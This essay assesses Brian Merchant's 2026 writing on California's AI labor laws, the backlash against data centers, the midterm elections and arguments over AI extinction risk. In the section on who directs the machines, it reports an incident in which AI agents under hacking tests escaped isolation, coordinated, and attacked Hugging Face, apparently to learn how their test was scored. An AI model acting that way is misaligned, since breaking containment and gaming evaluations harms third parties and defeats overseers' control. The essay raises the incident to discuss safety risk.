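| SB 947 | Bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely mainly on one, a person must corroborate the decision with supporting information. |
| SB 951 | Makes employers include information about AI in the advance notice of a mass layoff, relocation or closure, if automation wholly or substantially caused the job losses. |
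| AB 1883 | Restricts AI surveillance that infers workers' emotions or collects data from their nervous systems. |
| AB 1331 | Generally prohibits technological surveillance in workplace bathrooms. |
| AB 1979 | Gives health care professionals, rather than AI, the final say over patient care. |

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the two Senate bills because of compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). In *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, Merchant (2026) called the package a real victory and gave the unions most of the credit. He conceded that these were among the few such laws in the country, that some were narrow, and that legislators had scaled others down to pass them.

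SB 947 was weakened considerably before Newsom signed it. The final version has no appeals process, gives workers no right to sue to make an employer comply, and doesn't cover contractors, Khari Johnson of CalMatters reported in an article that Lost Coast Outpost (2026) reprinted as *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded*. Lorena Gonzalez, the union leader who led the campaign, told Johnson that SB 947 should have been stronger. After Newsom acted on more of the unions' nine bills, Johnson changed "only some" in the headline to "most".

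The loss of contractors matters especially to the people in Merchant's series. Freelance illustrators and copywriters aren't employees whom an algorithm could fire, and because they lose clients one at a time, they won't receive a mass layoff notice under SB 951 either. The strongest protections went to occupations that already had licenses or strong unions. Earlier in September, Newsom had signed laws that stop California State University from replacing faculty with AI and require public school employees to be human. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also lists a law that prohibits lawyers from delegating core legal work entirely to AI.

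SB 951 could at least improve the evidence. It directs the state's employment department to study AI's effect on hiring, and its notices will put employers' explanations for layoffs on record. But companies that now exaggerate AI's role to impress investors may play it down if admitting it brings paperwork and possible penalties.

Merchant counts a tax credit for local news as an AI labor law too. Outlets that publish original reporting can claim $20,000 for each of their first five full-time reporters, $15,000 for each additional one, and $7,500 for each part-timer. Matt Pearce, a former colleague of Merchant's at the Los Angeles Times who pushed for the bill, told him that it "changes the math of automation", because a publisher that replaces reporters with AI loses the credits. An outlet that replaced all five of its full-time reporters would lose $100,000 a year. The credit counters cheap,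 mediocre AI output more directly than a rule about firing, since it makes human reporters cheaper to employ, though taxpayers cover the difference.

Newsom vetoed a bill that would have made public employers give unions 45 days' notice before buying or introducing AI that affected their members. It was the bill closest to Merchant's own remedy. It would still have fallen short of the democratic control he wants, because unions could have objected to a system but not necessarily stopped it.

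## The backlash against big tech and the argument over extinction, 2025 and 2026

While California's unions were pressing Newsom, Merchant was also writing about people who had begun to fight technology companies outside the workplace. In September 2025 he published a piece headlined "The Luddite Renaissance is in full swing". Two months later he helped host the Luddite Tribunal in a packed Brooklyn bar, and the newsletter has since covered new Luddite events such as the Summer of Ludd. The movement was still small, but by August 2026 Merchant was writing about a much larger one.

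In *With the backlash to data centers, Flock and AI glasses* (2026), Merchant discussed three things that many Americans had come to dislike: AI data centers, the surveillance cameras that Flock supplies to towns and police, and Meta's AI-equipped Ray-Bans, which people were calling "pervert glasses". He cited a survey by the news site Heatmap in which 75 percent of Americans said they would oppose a data center where they lived. He remembered the "techlash" of Donald Trump's first term as mild by comparison. He thought the industry was in denial about the new anger, and noted that some of its defenders were calling the movement a Chinese-funded "psy-op".

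Data centers have existed for decades, so their existence alone can't explain the timing of the backlash. Selinger and Ramjee (2026), in *Americans Shrugged Off Surveillance. Then Came Flock and Data Centers*, argue that the technology has become more visible, and that people put up with a technology's harms for longer when they rarely notice it. This also helps answer Kyle Chayka's objection that an AI system has no single machine to smash, because a data center is a building and its neighbors can stop its construction. But the explanation is less encouraging for Merchant's labor reporting, because few people notice a translator's pay cut, and blocking a data center doesn't reverse it.

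### Sabotage and advocacy

Selinger and Ramjee list sabotage, lawsuits, lobbying and protest among the movement's methods. Merchant reports that a grand jury refused to indict a man caught on camera destroying Flock equipment, and that people cheer data center and Flock protesters as heroes. He cites both as evidence of how popular the resistance has become. He had also written a post on why the AI backlash had turned violent, and in September 2026 he discussed the "new wave of anti-tech action" with Jake Hanrahan of the outlet Popular Front.

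Explaining sabotage is different from calling for it, and Merchant says he prefers contracts and legislation. But he ends the notes to one September podcast with "hammers up", a slogan that fits a newsletter about Luddites but is less innocent when people are actually destroying cameras. The history in his own book is a reason for him to be cautious, since violence lost the Luddites much of the public's sympathy.

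Merchant is openly an advocate. He tells readers that they can stop the predatory form of AI he describes, and he wrote after the midterm elections that the result "should just be the beginning". Readers can allow for advocacy this open, but it is a bigger problem when he judges evidence about how well his own side is doing, as he did that November.

### The midterms

On November 3, 2026, the Democrats won their biggest majority in Congress in half a century. Two days later, in *A generative election* (2026), Merchant named data centers, AI and tech oligarchs among the biggest losers. In *‘There Is One Fight’*, an article for the technology site 404 Media, Koebler (2026) had already called the election a wholesale rejection of Silicon Valley's worldview.

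The local ballot measures are the best evidence for this reading. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counted 41 of them, 21 in Ohio, and found that voters chose restrictions or bans in all but one. Granville, Piqua and three other Ohio communities banned data centers outright, while Conneaut, Defiance and two more banned those using over 25 megawatts. Trump's unpopularity can't easily explain these results, because no party's candidate was on that part of the ballot. However, the measures came from places where opponents had organized. Trapnell also lists water, electricity, noise and land among the voters' worries, and someone could vote for a ban for those reasons while still being happy to use ChatGPT.

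The contests between candidates are harder to interpret. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with ads about holding technology companies to account, and by some estimates campaigns had spent $60 million on those ads. From 2020 to 2024, Democrats and their allies ran just two ads that mentioned big tech. Tech Oversight is an advocacy group that wants Democrats to keep campaigning this way, but it reasonably argues that campaigns test a message before they spend heavily on it.

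It is unclear whether the message won votes. In Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), Christian Britschgi acknowledges that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. He suggests that Republicans had turned against data centers too, so the issue did less to set Democrats apart. Campaigns may also have used the ads most in difficult races. Britschgi concludes that voters punished Trump's party for backing data centers, which carries some weight because he supports data centers himself and calls the opposition a moral panic.

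Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication were "AI boosters" by its own scoring. Judging whether that position hurt them requires knowing how many of the surviving Republicans were also boosters. Republicans in Congress were on average much friendlier to data centers than Democrats, so Republican losses would have removed many boosters even if no voter had thought about AI.

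Merchant has better examples. Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina, took $4.5 million in AI money, according to Newsweek, and lost to a Democrat whose ads called her "Data Center Darline". Elon Musk spent $212 million on Ken Paxton's Senate campaign in Texas, and James Talarico, who made an issue of the money, was ahead by 12 points when Merchant wrote. In a Los Angeles district, a challenger from the left beat Jimmy Gomez, a fellow Democrat, after attacking him for accepting support from Leading the Future, a fund set up by the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. The Gomez race is the strongest example because the national swing against Republicans can't explain it, but it is only one race.

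Pollsters got very different answers depending on how they asked. In *The Receipts* (2026), Xu, Tang and Smedley surveyed 3,000 midterm voters for Navigator Research about what had motivated them. Jennifer De Pinto reported exit polls on data centers for CBS News in *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), and Britschgi discussed an NBC poll taken in October.

| Question | Result |
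|---|---|
| Most important issue facing the country (NBC, October) | 3% chose AI data centers |
| Importance of data centers to the voter's choice (exit polls) | More than half called them crucial or a major factor |
| Top motive for voting (Navigator) | Inflation and the cost of living |
| A data center in the voter's own community (CBS exit polls) | Big majorities opposed, including most Republicans |

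These answers are compatible. A voter who mainly cares about prices can still call data centers a major factor, particularly if she blames them for her electricity bill. But voters can call every issue important when pollsters ask about each one separately. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology lobby group Chamber of Progress, pointed out that AI and data centers rated lowest of the five issues in the exit poll. According to CBS News, most Republicans who opposed a data center near them still voted Republican.

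Merchant concedes that most voters were almost certainly not talking about data centers, AI or Musk, and that the biggest issues were economic. He still calls the argument that AI and data centers weren't that important "pretty clearly nonsense", because people understand that inequality, data centers and billionaires' spending are linked. Some surely do, but almost any unpopular thing can be linked to the cost of living, so opponents of nearly anything could use this reasoning to claim the election as a victory. Voters did reject data centers almost everywhere they had the chance, and this anger probably helped Democrats somewhat. There is weaker evidence that people were voting against oligarchy, though Xu and colleagues found that corruption was among the issues that influenced voters.

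Policy may still change. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken a hard line on data centers.

### From a proposed ban to Coxon's resignation

Another fear about AI, that it might cause human extinction, had been in the news for much of that autumn. In May 2023, when the heads of AI companies were giving the same warning, Merchant proposed taking them at their word and banning commercial AI. The proposal is awkward for the executives whether or not the danger is real, because they should welcome a ban if they believe their own warnings, and people will suspect they don't if they fight it.

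In August 2025, as OpenAI released GPT-5 and considered a share sale that would value it at $500 billion, Merchant published "AI disagreements", about a long weekend he had spent at a leading conference for people who take the risk of human extinction from AI seriously. He has written that many AI engineers and founders have a personal "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity, and that figures of 10 to 25 percent are fairly common.

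On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (how to make AI systems do what people intend), then gave a personal estimate of more than 10 percent for the chance that AI will cause human extinction within the next decade.

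Friends who seldom discussed AI began asking Merchant whether it was going to kill everyone. Four days after the resignation, he answered no in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* (2026). He urged readers to worry instead about the AI companies, which were building systems for surveillance and automation and selling products explicitly intended to replace jobs. He also repeated the charge that these companies engage in "doom marketing", talking about extinction to impress investors, customers and governments with the power of their products.

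### Who directs the machines

Merchant dismisses the risk of extinction mainly because he thinks AI systems have no all-powerful minds of their own. He says AI systems have hacked companies and generated lists of people to kill because people "programmed, calibrated, and directed them to". This is a good account of who is responsible but a poor description of how at least one of the hacks happened.

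METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August 2026 on a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of many AI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents found a way to communicate, and many of them joined an attack on the platform, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. Merchant is right to blame OpenAI, which built the agents, gave them the task and failed to contain them, but nobody directed them to attack Hugging Face.

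Safety researchers worry about this kind of behavior, where a system pursues a goal people gave it by means they neither chose nor wanted. Merchant describes existential risk as the possibility that AI will become "sentient or semi-sentient" and set out to exterminate humanity, but the researchers' argument doesn't depend on sentience. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't have to feel anything to go after information about their scores, and a more capable system might do much more damage in the same way.

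A break-in is still a long way from the end of humanity. Hubinger's estimate is a personal judgment, and nobody can check it the way they could check an insurer's figures for house fires. People who think AI might kill everyone are also more likely than others to choose a career in AI safety. Hubinger considers current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety, so the estimate depends on what later systems will be able to do. These are good reasons to doubt the number, but they aren't enough to support Merchant's flat denial. Someone who thought the estimate was ten times too high would still see about a 1 percent chance of everyone dying, which is far too high to ignore.

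### Doom marketing

The marketing charge is plausible, though limited. Merchant points out that Sam Altman helped popularize the idea of an imminent, super-powerful AI by calling the technology he was building a risk to humanity's existence. Days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. An investor might read that as a claim about how good the product will soon be. Philip Ball goes further than Merchant, arguing in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry imposed the story of extinction on the public.

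"This is not a marketing stunt," Coxon wrote in a post that Merchant (2026) reproduced in *AI may "kill all humans," industry leaders say*. Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers use milder words with the press than in private. If so, they are doing the opposite of what an advertising campaign would require. It would also be odd for a company to advertise through an employee who quits and accuses it of recklessness. Amodei's essay called for outside observers and for laboratories and countries to cooperate on pacing the technology. Merchant himself says that people in the industry were obsessed with extinction before the AI boom, when they had much less to sell.

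Companies can believe a warning and still profit from it, so evidence of sincerity doesn't entirely refute the charge. Knowing whether investors and customers are more willing to pay when they hear that a product might kill them would help test the charge, but it wouldn't show whether extinction is possible. Burglar alarm companies profit from the fear of burglary, and burglaries still happen. Anyone who wants to show that AI can't cause extinction has to argue about what AI systems can do and whether people can control them.

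### Extinction and present harms

Many of AI's critics resent the attention that extinction receives. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic argues that AI is already doing damage in fields such as health care and war, without any need to wait for a possible catastrophe. Merchant made a similar complaint on his podcast in October, contrasting the coverage of Coxon with that of workers who protest present harms. One of Coxon's posts drew more than 26 million views, a far larger audience than an illustrator who lost her corporate clients could expect.

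Merchant's September post suggests that Coxon added to her audience rather than taking it away, since its subtitle says the idea of extinction "may help fuel the movement" against big tech. He thinks Coxon's warning spread further than earlier ones partly because people already distrusted AI companies, had seen some of the harms and knew how data centers burden their neighbors. Other critics on the left have also used such warnings. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* treats them as an argument against leaving ruthless private companies in charge of the technology, whether or not extinction comes.

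The timing is also mildly reassuring, because fear of extinction didn't crowd out the campaigns for the unions' AI bills or the data center measures. Newsom signed the bills three weeks after Coxon resigned, and voters passed nearly all the measures five weeks after that. There is little sign that the fear drove either campaign, since Heatmap had found 75 percent opposition to local data centers before Coxon said anything.

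The two causes sometimes need different policies. Outside observers in an AI laboratory might lower the risk of catastrophe, but they would not help a translator whose rates have fallen. A ban on new data centers could appeal to both camps, which may be one reason Merchant sees possible allies among people whose belief he rejects.

Merchant asked, in discussion with Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor, who wrote *End Times Fascism*, why people who think their product might kill everyone are still building it. That is a better question than whether the fear is a distraction. Karen Hao's point about companies casting their rivals as villains is one answer. It is fair to put this question to Anthropic and OpenAI even if the risk turns out to be tiny, because it concerns what their leaders are willing to do to other people given what they believe.

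### If AI is powerful

Merchant is confident that AI won't threaten humanity, and he is also skeptical more broadly about what it can do. The notes to the same September podcast recommend a "sharp and to-the-point takedown" of mathematical proofs by AI, in which the blogger Tante explains "what purpose they really serve". Ten weeks later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, and a computer had checked every step.

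The proof is correct, even if a company can use it for publicity. A recommendation is a small thing, but readers who relied on the newsletter to judge what AI could do that autumn would have been badly prepared for November.

Merchant's argument about work would survive the correction. Some parts of it depend on AI being mediocre, such as the claim that companies use it as an excuse for layoffs they wanted anyway, or that they will rehire the people they let go. But the central claim, about employers' leverage, gets stronger as AI improves. The stocking frames and gig mills of 1811 worked, and the argument in Merchant's book never depended on their being useless.

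Powerful AI would be a bigger problem for his remedy of giving workers a say in how employers introduce AI. Workers can bargain over new technology because their employers still need them. A strike by translators does little harm to a company whose software translates well without them. If AI could do most jobs, workers would have much less bargaining power, and people would have to protect their incomes mainly as voters, through taxes or public ownership.
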